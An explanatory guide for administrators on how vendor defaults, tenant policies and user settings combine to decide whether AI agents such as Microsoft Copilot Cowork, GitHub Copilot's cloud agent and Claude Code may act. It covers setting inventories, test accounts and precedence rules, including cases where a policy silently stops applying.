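# Tracing responsibility for AI agent activation across vendor, tenant and user settings

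## How vendor, administrator and user settings decide whether an AI agent acts

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending mail or editing files, rather than only answering questions. Many office workers encounter agents in cloud software, which the company that sells it (the vendor) runs on its own machines and customers use over the internet. Each customer organisation has a separate space in the service, called its tenant. Administrators have authority over the tenant and set policy for everyone in it, while users switch features on or off for themselves. Whether an agent may act for a given user at a given moment depends on how all these settings combine. The outcome is called the activation decision, but often nobody has made it deliberately. Instead, the vendor's defaults settle part of it, an administrator settles another part for an unrelated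 reason, and the user clicks through the remaining prompts.

Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork describes an agent in the Microsoft 365 office suite that takes a user's request in ordinary language, breaks it into steps and carries them out across mail, calendar, chat and stored files. Microsoft also uses "agent" more broadly, for software that performs "tasks or interactions", so its counts of the agents in a tenant can include some that only converse.

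### What each party can and cannot change

The vendor writes the software, chooses the defaults and sets limits that no customer can lift. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, for example, cannot delete files or folders in OneDrive or SharePoint, even for a user who could delete them by hand. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*, customers can use Cowork only in regions supported by Anthropic, which supplies models for the product. The vendor does not decide which employees get access, nor does it write their requests.

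Administrators control an agent through the settings that the vendor provides. Microsoft's list for Cowork covers billing, whether users can discover the agent, which plugins and models they may use, and whether the agent may operate a web browser. The list does not include a separate setting for moving files, so an administrator who wants the agent to draft documents but leave shared folders alone must use other means, such as the access rights on the folders. Administrators can also decide for users, by installing an agent for people who never asked for it or blocking one across the organisation.

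Users have the least control. In Cowork they choose a model from the list their organisation allows, write their own instructions for the agent, schedule recurring tasks, and approve or cancel individual actions. They cannot remove a plugin that an administrator has deployed. They also cannot give the agent access to anything their own account cannot reach, because Cowork inherits the user's permissions. Whoever gave the user access to a folder, perhaps years before the agent existed, therefore also determined what the agent can reach, though that person appears on no settings page for agents.

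### One request, from licence to approval

In a hypothetical case, Ruth, who works in the estimating department of a building firm, asks the firm's office assistant to tidy the shared folder for the Harbour Road job. The assistant renames and moves 212 files, and the next morning the site manager's links to the current drawings no longer work. Ruth's request is ordinary, and Microsoft lists reorganising files across OneDrive and SharePoint among the intended uses of Cowork.

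Before the assistant moved any files, Ruth needed an entitlement, a right to use the feature that comes from a licence or service plan. The firm's administrator, Tomas, had given her a licence in the spring, when the product only drafted text. Without it, the assistant would never have appeared on her screen. A licence is not always enough. itelio's *Copilot Cowork generally available today*, which reproduces a Microsoft notice, lists both a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence and usage-based billing as conditions for Cowork. Under usage-based billing, the organisation pays for what its users do with the agent.

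The next setting was the vendor's default, which in Ruth's case had file actions on. If they had been off, her request would have failed until somebody at the firm turned them on. Real vendors ship features both on and off, and the default can differ between customers of the same product. According to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork launches worldwide*, Cowork was off by default at its general release, and administrators had to enable it for the tenant and then set access for users and groups. Yet Millward (2026), in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul*, reported that from 2 November 2026 Microsoft would turn on usage-based billing by default for eligible services under its small and midsize business licences. If Cowork counts as eligible, a small firm can meet the billing condition without anyone there changing a setting.

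Tomas could have overridden the vendor's default with a tenant policy forbidding agents to change files, but he never opened that setting, so the default applied. His one deliberate choice was to add the estimating department to a pilot group for the assistant. If he had left the estimators out, Ruth could not have used the assistant even with her licence. Microsoft has a comparable control for agents in general, which can allow all users, no users, or specific users and groups. With the last option, only the selected people can use agents, even if others have permission to install them.

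Ruth had two remaining chances to stop the move. The first was a setting in her own preferences that let the assistant work in shared folders. It was on when she first opened the program, and she didn't change it. Turning it off would have limited the assistant to her own files. The second chance came when the assistant showed her a plan and asked for approval before moving the first file. She could have cancelled, but she chose to skip further prompts, and the assistant moved 211 files without asking again.

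Cowork users have much the same choice. They can approve an action once, approve it and skip the prompt for similar actions in the current conversation, or cancel. It is less clear how far the prompt protects a shared folder. Microsoft's card lists modifying files among the sensitive actions that need approval when it describes safety measures, but its description of how Cowork processes a request mentions only sending, posting and scheduling. An administrator who relies on the prompt should test it on a folder of copies.

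In this case the agent could act only if every setting allowed the request, so no one party turned it on alone. Tomas turned it on for a group, the vendor turned on the part that moves files, and Ruth started it. The later tests of responsibility address how much weight each contribution should bear.

### Available, permitted, triggered

People who argue about an incident like Ruth's often answer different questions without noticing: whether the agent was available to her, whether it was permitted to take this action, and what made it act at that moment. If Tomas says he never allowed agents to move files and Ruth says the assistant was in her menu, both may be telling the truth, because he is talking about permission and she is talking about availability.

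Even availability can depend on two settings. In Microsoft 365, one setting controls whether users can see agents that need usage-based billing, and another, under cost management, controls whether they can use them. According to Microsoft, turning on billing for a user makes these agents visible to that user even if the visibility setting is off. Agents that Microsoft builds also stay visible when an administrator has disallowed them, although users cannot install them. The forum thread *Cannot Access Cowork* shows the resulting confusion. A user with a licence was stuck at "Request Sent", and the reply explained that being able to discover Cowork lets a person request it but does not authorise paid use. This is only one forum reply, but it agrees with Microsoft's documentation. A screenshot of the assistant's icon in Ruth's menu would prove that she could see the assistant, but not that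 she could use it.

Permission determines which actions an agent may take. A tenant can make Cowork available but use a separate setting to block it from using a web browser. Similarly, if Ruth had had access to the assistant but only read permission for the Harbour Road folder, it could have summarised the drawings but not moved them.

Software used to act when a person typed a request, but now it sometimes suggests the task itself. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) describes a routing feature that may recommend moving a task from Chat, which answers questions, to Cowork, which acts. Copilot transfers the task if the user agrees, so the user is consenting to something the vendor's software proposed. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) went further for customers in Frontier, its early-access programme. Cowork now reads signals in a user's mail, meetings and chats, suggests tasks,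 and starts on one as soon as the user picks it.

An agent can also act when nobody is present. Cowork users can schedule a request to run every morning or every week. Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) describes an agent that works around the clock on goals and routines its user has described, even after she has switched off her laptop. Administrators decide whether Autopilot's actions are approved automatically, so a safeguard that Ruth held in the folder case can pass to Tomas. If Ruth had scheduled a weekly tidy-up in June, the trigger for a move in October would be the request she wrote four months earlier, but the permission would depend on the settings in force in October, so an investigator would need both dates.

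### On, off and unset

An on/off setting can have a third state, in which nobody has set it. Policies in Group Policy, the Windows feature for controlling many computers and accounts centrally, work this way. Microsoft's *Why do Group Policy settings require me to have a degree* (2011) explains the three states. "Enabled" changes the behaviour in the way the policy's title describes. "Disabled" restores the default behaviour. "Not configured" means "Let somebody else decide", and Windows looks for another policy that specifies the behaviour. Many titles are negative, so disabling a policy named "Don't do XYZ automatically" makes Windows do XYZ automatically. A note that reads "policy disabled" therefore needs to include the policy's title to show what Windows was set to do.

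In cloud software, the vendor ultimately decides what happens when an administrator leaves a setting unconfigured, though another setting can also affect the result. For example, if an administrator does not configure the web search policy in Copilot, Microsoft makes web search available to users by default, unless the administrator has disabled a separate policy on optional online features in Office.

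An administrator who leaves a setting unset depends on the vendor's default. If that default is on, their agents behave the same way as those of an administrator who chose "on", until the vendor changes the default. In Microsoft's identity service, Entra, administrators can explicitly accept this dependence for some settings by selecting "Microsoft managed", which lets Microsoft enable or disable the setting. In the summer of 2026, Microsoft changed how Entra chooses a sign-in method for tenants in that state. It told customers that tenants with the setting at "Enabled" or "Disabled" would see no change. This example concerns sign-in, not agents, but leaving an agent's switch unset exposes a tenant to changes of default in the same way.

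A settings page also does not always show that a value is unset. Access to agents in Microsoft 365 defaults to "All users", so the same option is selected whether an administrator considered the options and kept it or never opened the page and left the choice to the vendor. Tomas's blank policy on file actions is ambiguous too, because an administrator can leave a setting blank on purpose, content with the vendor's value.

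### Inheritance

A setting left unset at one level usually inherits its value from another level. In Group Policy, administrators gather settings into policy objects and attach these to containers in the organisation's directory of accounts and computers. Microsoft's *Group Policy Precedence* states that child containers inherit policy from parent containers. Windows applies the computer's own policies first, then those for the site, then the domain (the organisation's network of accounts), and then each organisational unit, such as a department.

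TechTarget's *When does AD domain joined Group Policy override local* gives the example of a firewall that the computer's local policy turns off. The site policy is "Not configured", so it doesn't change the earlier setting, and the firewall stays off at that stage. According to Microsoft's *Group Policy Processing*, an administrator can also mark a higher-level policy as enforced so that lower-level policies cannot override it, and a department can block policies it would otherwise inherit.

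Cloud suites also layer their settings. Administrators can set the web search policy for a whole tenant and vary it for particular groups or users. The effective setting is the value that applies once all the layers have combined. When two layers differ, the product's precedence rule determines which one applies, though some settings are instead combined under a merge rule, for example by joining two lists. Ruth's effective setting for file actions was "on", inherited from the vendor because the tenant policy held no value of its own.

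### What a log of actions leaves out

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing means using that evidence to reconstruct what happened, check it against policy and assign responsibility.

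Suppose the building firm's log holds one entry for each file that moved, with the time, Ruth's account, the name of the assistant, and the old and new locations. The 212 entries record what happened well, but they would look exactly the same whether Tomas had switched file actions on after careful thought, the vendor had changed its default the week before, or Ruth had turned on the shared-folder switch five minutes earlier. Checking the settings afterwards doesn't reliably show which of these occurred, because someone may have changed them since, quite possibly in response to the incident.

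Nian and colleagues describe a similar gap between agents. When one agent hands a task to another, which then calls an outside service, the log shows which agent made the call but not who started the task, and this breaks the chain of responsibility. They take the typical chain to run from user to agent to skill to tool to service. For Ruth's folder, the chain has to start earlier, with the vendor's default and the administrator's policy, because those determined what her request could trigger.

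They also prove a small proposition that applies to her case. If checking a rule requires a certain field, and no relevant entry contains that field, then the log is not enough to determine whether anyone broke the rule, however many events it holds. If the firm's rule is that agents may change shared files only where an administrator has explicitly allowed it, then the log's 212 entries are not enough to determine whether the assistant broke it, because none of them records the origin of the setting.

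## Listing every setting that can switch an agent on

A firm has to know that a setting exists before it can record where the setting's value came from. Microsoft spreads the controls for a single agent over several pages of its admin centre, and some conditions have no page. The administrator therefore starts by choosing one agent and listing every condition that must hold before the agent can act for a user.

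The settings should be listed separately for each agent, because agents in the same menu can depend on different settings. According to Topedia Blog's *Explained for Copilot Agents*, in January 2026 administrators could choose which users received Microsoft's People agent but not which users received its Word agent.

For each condition, the administrator records who can change it, where the control is, what the default is, whom it covers and whether the customer can see it. The administrator also records the date of the check, since vendors rewrite their documentation. The vendor's page for the agent is the place to start, but it rarely lists every condition. It helps to go through the usual kinds of condition as well and write "does not apply" where one doesn't, because an empty row could mean that nobody checked.

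### The chain behind the Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents

Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents, which run on Anthropic's models, create a file from a written description and save it to the user's OneDrive. In March 2026 Microsoft required the user to have a Copilot licence, the tenant or the user to have access to the Frontier preview programme, and a global administrator (the most powerful role in a tenant) to turn on Anthropic's models. Topedia Blog reported that users in Frontier could find the agents in their menu but could not use them until an administrator had enabled Anthropic.

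Microsoft's announcement was an unreliable guide to this chain because successive versions differ on whether a tenant needed Frontier (Microsoft, 2026). Two administrators who saved different versions could have listed different settings.

The chain is now shorter, because by June 2026 Microsoft had dropped Frontier from the requirements. Microsoft said that it installs the agents itself and that they appear for users with or without a Copilot licence, provided the tenant has Anthropic enabled. The support page it offered in September doesn't mention Frontier either, and it tells users who can't find the agents that their administrator may need to allow Anthropic's models. But it contradicts the June page on licences, first limiting the agents to people with a Copilot licence and then describing what they can do for people without one. The tenant therefore still needs Anthropic enabled but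 no longer needs Frontier, and an administrator can find out whether users need a licence only by trying an unlicensed account.

The requirements for Copilot Cowork have also changed. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* listed a licence, Frontier enrolment, permission for Microsoft-built agents and Anthropic as a provider. Cowork now requires usage-based billing, which an inventory copied from that preview notice would omit.

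### The completed table

The table gives the conditions for the Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents in an ordinary commercial tenant, as Microsoft's documentation stood in autumn 2026.

| Condition | Who controls it | Where | Default | Whom it covers | Can the customer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot licence (need disputed) | Administrator | Licences page | None until an administrator assigns one | Each user | Yes |
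| Service plan within the licence | Microsoft bundles it; administrator can turn it off | Licence details | On | Each user or licence group | Yes, but its effect needs testing |
| Region | Microsoft | No control | Sets the default for Anthropic's models | Whole tenant | Yes |
| Tenant creation date | Microsoft | No control | Affects a separate Anthropic setting for the Office apps | Tenants in the EU, EFTA and UK | The date, yes; its effect, not always |
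| Staged rollout | Microsoft | No control | Unknown | Some tenants, then some users | No |
| Tenant switch: Anthropic's models | Administrator | Copilot settings, AI providers | On in most regions; off in the EU, EFTA and UK | All, some or no users | Yes |
| Tenant switch: access to agents | Administrator | Agent settings, User access | All users | All, some or no users | Yes |
| Assignment of this agent | Microsoft | The agent's own page | Installed for everyone | Whole tenant | Yes, but the administrator can only block it for all |
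| Sharing | Administrator | Agent settings, Sharing | All users | Does not apply: covers only agents made in Agent Builder | Yes |
| Group membership | Administrator | Entra | Depends on the group | Members | Yes |
| User preference | User | Agent menu | Check on a new account | One user | The user can |
| Connected data | Whoever grants access to files | Each folder or site | The user's existing access | Each user | Yes, in many places |
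| Approval mode | Microsoft | No control | The agent shows a preview | Each request | Only while using the agent |

Region matters because Microsoft sets different defaults for models from Anthropic, a subprocessor (a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf). The models are on by default for most commercial customers but off for those in the EU, the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and the UK. Government clouds have neither the models nor a switch for them, so an administrator there could search the settings pages and find nothing to record.

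According to the same documentation, only global administrators can change the switch. Everywan's *Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot*, which draws on a July 2026 revision, says that AI Administrators can change it too. To find out who could have enabled the agents, Tomas needs to know who holds either role. He should also note which groups the switch covers, because in late April 2026 Microsoft began letting administrators assign outside model providers to particular users or groups. Since then, someone can give Ruth the agents by adding her to a covered group, without opening the Copilot settings.

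The tenant's creation date affects a second Anthropic setting, which governs Copilot inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft turns it on by default for EU, EFTA and UK tenants created after 25 March 2026 and refers owners of older tenants to the Message Center, where it posts notices to administrators. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces one such notice, according to which the setting comes on from 4 May 2026 unless the customer changes it. This setting should not switch on the agents, because Microsoft describes it as covering only Copilot within the Office apps, and users open the agents from the Copilot app. The list should still include it, because an administrator could easily mistake it for the setting that does switch them on.

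No customer can fill in the rollout row with confidence. Microsoft (2026) releases Copilot features to some users in a tenant before the rest, so two colleagues with identical settings can have different agents. When users asked whether they had to enable Anthropic for the generally released versions, Microsoft answered that many of them just had to wait for the release to reach their tenant.

The Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents have an availability tab for per-agent assignment, but its options were greyed out when Topedia Blog examined them. The blog assumed this was a bug for several months, then opened a support case. Microsoft Support replied that Microsoft deploys these agents to everyone and manages their availability itself. An administrator can keep them from particular users only by removing one of the prerequisites for those users.

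The last two rows concern what an agent can do once it is available. With a Copilot licence, the agents can draw on any files, emails and meetings that the user may open, while unlicensed users get web results and limited file attachment. For approval, the agents show a preview of the file, and Microsoft documents no setting for this. In Copilot Cowork, the user can write an approval rule into the request itself, as in a Microsoft sample prompt that ends by asking to review the email before it is sent. Such a rule does not appear on a settings page, so an inventory for Cowork also needs the text of scheduled requests.

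### Switches that are narrower than their names

Microsoft's sharing control restricts who can create links that open an agent to the whole organisation. By default, everyone with access to agents could create such links, according to Topedia Blog's *Admins can now restrict who can share Copilot Studio Lite agents* (2025). Even with "No users" selected, people can still share agents with named individuals. Microsoft applies the control only to agents made with Agent Builder, its simplest tool for building them.

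A block can also apply in only some apps. Microsoft's *Manage SharePoint agents in Copilot Control System* introduced a way to block agents in SharePoint, the company's document-sharing service, but the block applied only in Copilot Chat. Blocked agents still worked in SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams.

GitHub's *Blocking agentic features in your enterprise* explains that most of a company's Copilot policies apply only to people who get their licence from that company. So a contractor with a personal plan can use the coding agent in the company's repositories even if the company has turned it off for its staff. A separate setting blocks the agent in those repositories for everyone. The scope column for a GitHub agent should record whether a policy applies to the person or the repository.

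A vendor's own pages sometimes contradict each other about what a setting controls. Microsoft (2026) describes a setting called "Core 1P Agents" that controls whether users can reach its Researcher agent, but Microsoft also states that no agent-related settings apply to Researcher or Analyst. The second statement fits Microsoft's *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025), under which both stayed available even where an administrator had disabled agents. The inventory should include both statements until a test shows which is correct.

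### Service plans as hidden switches

A licence is a bundle of service plans, each giving access to part of the product. *We thought agents were off. Licensing proved us wrong*, an account by practitioners who manage Copilot, describes what happens when an administrator overlooks these plans. Setting access to agents to "No users" removed the agent builder from Teams and the Copilot app. Users might still build agents on the website of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's fuller tool for making them, because the Copilot Studio plan in their licence was still active.

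The account is about the right to build agents, which is separate from the right to use them, so each needs its own row. According to the account, at least two Copilot licences have nearly identical names but contain different plans, so "Copilot licence: yes" is too vague an entry. Tomas should record the exact licence and the state of each plan in it.

New plans are added to licences over time and are on by default. The practitioners' solution was a daily script that compares the plans in each licence with an approved list, then logs and turns off any plan that isn't on the list. This suits a firm that forbids building agents before a risk review. However, a feature that staff are waiting for may never appear, which is presumably why the practitioners advise recording what was disabled and why.

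### Sessions that never read the policy

An administrator can set the right switch to the right value and still have no effect on some sessions. The clearest documentation of this is Anthropic's, for its coding agent, Claude Code. Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's Claude Desktop app (separate from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork), runs its sessions on Claude Code.

Organisations control Claude Code through managed settings, which override a developer's own. They can deliver these from an admin console on Anthropic's website or store them on each device. Where a session runs determines which of the two sources it can read.

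| Session | Reads policy from the console? | Reads policy on the device? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a developer's machine | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | Yes | No |
| Claude Tag in Anthropic's cloud | No | No |
| Cowork on the user's machine | No | Yes, by default |
| Cowork in a full virtual machine | No | No |
| Cowork on Anthropic's remote machines | No | No |

Suppose an administrator uses the console to stop Claude Code from reading a folder of payroll files. That rule doesn't cover a developer who opens Cowork on the same laptop unless the administrator has also put it in the device policy. If the organisation requires Cowork to run in a full virtual machine (a simulated computer sealed off from the real one), the device policy doesn't cover the session either. An administrator might well choose the virtual machine for safety without realising that the payroll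 rule won't apply there.

Some controls still apply to these sessions. Claude Tag has its own admin settings, and Anthropic's website enforces the console's restrictions on plugin marketplaces when someone adds a marketplace there, wherever Cowork runs. But each kind of session needs its own row in the inventory. To check a given machine, administrators can run `/status`, which shows the source of the managed settings in force and any source that Claude Code skipped, and `claude doctor`, which lists entries that Claude Code dropped as invalid.

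### The 2025 reports about the "no users" policy

In 2025 several websites reported a more serious failure, in which Copilot agents remained available even though administrators had blocked them for everyone. Digital Watch's *Copilot policy flaw allows unauthorized access to AI agents* says that Microsoft's software did not enforce a policy called "NoUsersCanAccessAgent", that users could still install agents such as ExpenseTrackerBot and HRQueryAgent, and that administrators had to run a command to disable each agent. It cites no source. *Microsoft Copilot Agent Policy Let Any Users Access AI Agents*, a notice from the Nigerian communications regulator's security team (NCC-CSIRT), links the problem to a release of 107 agents in May 2025 and credits a news site, Cybersecurity News.

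joshuaberkowitz.us' *Microsoft Copilot Agent Policy Flaw* credits a different news site, GBHackers, and describes a different fault. According to that article, users could reach agents through a programming interface that did not apply administrators' restrictions, and Microsoft had fixed this by August 2025. None of the three accounts names the person who discovered the problem or quotes a reply from Microsoft.

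This evidence is weak because the accounts are second-hand and conflict on how the policy failed and whether Microsoft repaired it. The service-plan problem is better documented, with a mechanism that any administrator with a Copilot licence can check. It could also lead people to make much the same complaint. An investigator should not cite the 2025 reports as proof that a "No users" policy failed in a particular tenant, but they are a good reason to test the policy before relying on it.

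### Filling in the list and keeping it current

Most of the list has to be copied by hand. michev.info's *The sad state of governance APIs for Copilot and Agent 365* found in July 2026 that Microsoft's API, the interface through which programs request data, could read only five of the few dozen Copilot settings in the admin centre. None of the five appears in the table above. A script could also use the API to export a tenant's agents, and returned 251 in the example, but the export required a paid Agent 365 licence.

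For those five, at least, the API distinguishes "off" from unset, which it returns as "null". For image generation, a raw value of 1 means disabled and 0 means enabled, so the inventory should give the meaning next to the number.

A finished list also goes out of date. *Restrict who can upload advanced agents and plugins to Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Asböck, 2026) reports that Microsoft added a control in September 2026 over who may upload advanced agents and plugins to Copilot and Cowork, so a list made in August would not include it. Defaults also change. *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (ChangePilot, 2026) says Anthropic's Claude models turn on by default in Copilot on 9 December, so defaults recorded before then need to be checked again.

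### Checking the list with test accounts

To check the inventory, the administrator creates one test account for each combination of licence, group and region. Before signing in, the administrator uses the inventory to predict whether each account can use the agent, and writes the predictions down.

Suppose Ruth's firm has one tenant in the UK and another in the United States. Both limit agents to the estimating department, and nobody has changed the Anthropic switch in either. Tomas needs eight accounts to cover every combination of two licence states, two groups and two regions. Under the defaults in the table, none of the four UK accounts should see the Word agent. In the American tenant, the licensed estimator should be able to use it, and the two accounts outside the department should not. Tomas writes "unknown" for the unlicensed estimator because Microsoft's pages conflict.

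He then waits before testing, preferably for a full day, because a test on the same afternoon could show the old state. Topedia Blog found that the agents became available within a few hours after the last prerequisite was met, but Bereket (2026), an administrator trying to remove Copilot from Word and Excel, reported that the changes took effect after about 24 hours.

On each account, Tomas records whether the agent appears, whether it opens and whether it creates a file. He repeats this in the Copilot app on the web, on the desktop and in Teams. He also tries the Copilot Studio website directly, in case a service plan allows access even though the menu hides the option.

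If an agent works where it should not according to the list, a row is missing or wrong, and the first things to check are the service plans and the scope of each switch. If an agent is absent where Tomas expected it, he may have missed a prerequisite, or the rollout may not have reached that account. Comparing it with a second account that has the same licence, group and region can help distinguish these causes. If only one of the two accounts has the agent after a day, staged rollout is the likely reason, though Tomas would have to ask Microsoft to confirm it.

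## Working out which setting takes effect

Tomas now has a tested list of settings, but he still needs to know what happens when the firm and one of its users set the same switch differently, or when neither has changed it. Each product has its own rules for this, so two products with identical switches can give different results.

Resolution is the step that turns the layers' values into the effective setting. It works like a function that takes a value of on, off or unset from each layer and returns either on or off:

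`effective setting = resolve(tenant value, user value, vendor default)`

The vendor default is always on or off, because the software has to do something when nobody has chosen. The function handles one setting at a time, so Tomas has to apply it to each layered setting on his list.

### Rules for combining values

GitHub Copilot and Claude Code between them use these six rules, and a single product can use several.

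```
Ordered override:   go through the layers from highest to lowest
                    return the first value that is set, or the default

Any "off" wins:     if any layer is off, return off
                    otherwise, if any layer is on, return on
                    otherwise, return the default

Any "on" wins:      if any layer is on, return on
                    otherwise, if any layer is off, return off
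                    otherwise, return the default

Strictest value:    return the strictest value that any layer sets,
                    or the default

Joined lists:       return every entry on any layer's list

First source only:  find the highest-ranked source that sets anything
                    return its value for this setting, or the default
```

The strictest-value rule extends "any off wins" to settings with more than two values. Claude Code, for instance, has a setting to accept, hold or refuse messages from a user's other sessions. If one layer has "hold" and another has "refuse", the rule returns "refuse".

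Joining lists can tighten or loosen control over an agent. Joining lists of forbidden folders restricts it further, while joining lists of permitted commands lets it do more.

Ordered override is easy to confuse with first source only. Suppose the tenant's policy sets how long to keep transcripts but leaves file actions unset, while Ruth's own settings turn file actions off. Under ordered override, Ruth's "off" applies because the tenant's policy has no value for file actions. Under first source only, the software selects the tenant's policy because it sets at least one value, ignores all of Ruth's settings, and uses the vendor's default for file actions.

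### The nine combinations of tenant and user values

A common form of ordered override uses the tenant value if there is one, otherwise the user value, and otherwise the vendor default. The table shows the result for each combination and who decided it.

| | User on | User off | User unset |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tenant on** | On (tenant) | On (tenant) | On (tenant) |
| **Tenant off** | Off (tenant) | Off (tenant) | Off (tenant) |
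| **Tenant unset** | On (user) | Off (user) | Default (vendor) |

The tenant decides the outcome in six of the nine combinations, the user in two and the vendor in one. But these counts don't show how often each party decides in practice. Suppose a firm has 400 staff, its administrator has never opened the setting, and 380 of the staff have never opened their preferences. The vendor's default then applies to 95 per cent of the staff, and changing it can affect only those 380 people.

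A setting can also be unset because a user turned it off. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, when a user turns on fast mode, which gives quicker answers at a higher price, Claude Code saves this in the user's settings file. When the user turns it off, Claude Code deletes the entry. The file then looks the same as if the user had never turned on fast mode.

If a vendor doesn't document its rule, Tomas can find it with two tests in which the tenant and the user disagree.

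| Rule | Tenant on, user off | Tenant off, user on |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant value first | On | Off |
| User value first | Off | On |
| Any "off" wins | Off | Off |
| Any "on" wins | On | On |

Each rule gives a different pair of results. A third test, with the tenant setting on and the user setting unset, shows how the product treats an unset value. All four rules should return "on", so a result of "off" suggests that the product treats unset as off.

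### GitHub Copilot users with two licences

On GitHub, which hosts software projects, a company can have an enterprise account that contains several organisations, such as its departments. For most Copilot policies, the enterprise's administrators can turn a feature on, turn it off or let each organisation decide. Most of these policies apply to users through the organisation that grants their licence, so someone with licences from two organisations can be subject to conflicting policies.

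Suppose Leila, a developer, has Copilot licences from two organisations in her company, Web and Payments, and the enterprise lets each organisation choose its own settings. Web has enabled Copilot's cloud agent, which works on code on GitHub's servers, and semantic indexing of non-GitHub repositories, which lets Copilot search by meaning through code stored elsewhere. Payments has disabled both features.

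Leila gets the cloud agent but not the indexing. For the cloud agent, GitHub applies the least restrictive policy among her organisations, so Web's "on" enables it for her everywhere, even though the owner of Payments sees "Disabled" on the settings page. For semantic indexing, GitHub applies the most restrictive policy, and every organisation must explicitly choose "Enabled". If Payments had never configured either feature, Leila would get the same result, because an unconfigured indexing policy counts as disabled.

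GitHub uses the least restrictive policy for most features, including Copilot's command-line tool, web search and agent mode in code editors. It uses the most restrictive policy for the features it considers most sensitive, which are indexing, access to usage metrics, suggestions that match public code, and code review for members without a licence. These features seem to have more to do with data, copyright and cost than with what an agent may do, since the cloud agent, which can change code, is not among them.

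The rule usually reverses when the licences come from different enterprises. If Leila also has a licence from a client whose enterprise has disabled the cloud agent, she loses it. GitHub documents the two rules separately, but together they imply this formula:

`cloud agent = (Web on OR Payments on) AND client on`

GitHub lists two exceptions to the rule across enterprises. One is Spark, its tool for building apps. The other is paid usage of AI credits, where each enterprise's policy applies to that enterprise and not to the user.

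"Let organizations decide" doesn't cover people who receive their licence directly from the enterprise. For these users, a separate GitHub setting determines whether policies set to that option default to on or off.

### What "unconfigured" means in Copilot

An unconfigured enterprise policy is different from one that lets organisations decide. In November 2025, GitHub (2025) fixed a fault that had sometimes allowed organisations to enable a feature when the enterprise policy was unconfigured. The organisation's policy now defaults to disabled in that case. GitHub left existing "Enabled" values unchanged, but an organisation that switches to "Disabled" cannot switch back unless the enterprise permits it. Two organisations under the same unconfigured policy can therefore have different values, depending on whether each enabled the feature before the fix and has kept it enabled since.

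One of GitHub's pages uses the label "No policy" for the option to let organisations decide. An administrator who writes "no policy" in an inventory could therefore mean either that the enterprise delegated the choice or that nobody made one.

For AI models, an unconfigured value now usually has the opposite effect. GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026) describes a default model policy that took effect gradually between 26 August and 1 September. Models that nobody has configured move to a state called "Delegate to default policy" and follow a single switch, which is on unless an administrator turns it off. The switch does not turn on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, or models outside GitHub's data retention agreement.

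Each model's setting shows whether an administrator enabled the model, disabled it or delegated the choice, so a reader can tell an explicit "on" from an inherited one. GitHub is considering removing the "Delegate to default policy" state so that every policy reflects an intentional choice.

GitHub has also announced a default policy for generally available Copilot features. Once it takes effect, administrators will need to know its value to tell what an unconfigured feature does. GitHub (2026) also plans to put the cloud agent, Copilot Chat on its website and Copilot Chat in its mobile app under a single policy. All three currently follow the least restrictive organisation's setting, but a company that allows chat and blocks the agent should check whether it can still do so after the change.

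### Claude Code's five levels

For most settings, Claude Code uses ordered override. Anthropic ranks five levels, from highest to lowest:

1. Managed settings, which the organisation deploys
2. Settings that the user types on the command line for one session
3. The user's own settings for one project
4. The project's shared settings, which the team keeps with the code
5. The user's own settings for all projects

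Suppose a developer turns off background agents in her settings for all projects. Her team's shared settings file for one project turns them on, and that file ranks higher, so they are on in that project. She can turn them off in her own settings for the project. But if the organisation's managed settings turn them on, none of her files can override that.

Her one remaining way to turn off background agents is to set an environment variable in her terminal before starting Claude Code. This disables them for that session, and no settings file can turn them back on. Claude Code therefore combines the settings files by ordered override, then combines the result with the environment variable under "any off wins".

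Some environment variables work differently. A developer can use one to override the model set in managed settings, because Anthropic treats that model as a starting default. To limit the choice, the organisation has to deploy a list of allowed models.

Claude Code combines most lists from different settings levels. It adds a developer's list of pre-approved actions to the organisation's list, unless the organisation has specified that only managed rules count. The developer's list doesn't override a managed rule that requires Claude Code to ask first.

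### Keys for which a stricter lower value counts

Anthropic lists eleven keys (named settings) for which a stricter value at a lower level can override managed settings. One of these keys, when set to true, stops Claude Code from reading files outside the project folder. The restriction applies if either the organisation or a developer sets the key to true, even if the other sets it to false.

Where the stricter value is set can also matter. Suppose managed settings have "accept" for messages from other sessions, and a developer wants "refuse". Her "refuse" applies if she puts it in her settings for one project, but the managed "accept" overrides it if she puts it in her settings for all projects. To predict the result, an administrator has to know which files count for that key, as well as which value is stricter.

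### A policy file that Claude Code skips

Managed settings can come from several sources. Anthropic ranks the admin console highest, then policies from device-management software, then a managed settings file on the machine. A part of the Windows registry that users can edit ranks last, and Claude Code reads it only when no administrator's source is present.

By default, Claude Code combines these sources under a rule called "first-wins", which is a form of first source only. Suppose an administrator puts this file on every developer's laptop:

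```json
{
  "permissions": { "deny": ["Read(./payroll/**)"] },
  "enableArtifact": false
}
```

The file stops Claude Code from reading the payroll folder and turns off a tool that publishes its work as web pages. A month later, a colleague uses the admin console to set how long Claude Code keeps transcripts:

```json
{ "cleanupPeriodDays": 30 }
```

The console now delivers a policy, so Claude Code uses that policy and ignores the file. The payroll rule stops applying even though nobody edited it, and Claude Code shows no warning.

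The publishing tool stays off because its setting is one of a few that Claude Code reads from every administrator's source. An administrator who checked only that tool would wrongly conclude that the whole file was in effect.

In the `/status` output, the "Setting sources" line shows "Enterprise managed settings (remote)", which means the policy came from the console. The file appears on a second line, "Skipped sources". If it had never reached the laptop, it would not appear on either line.

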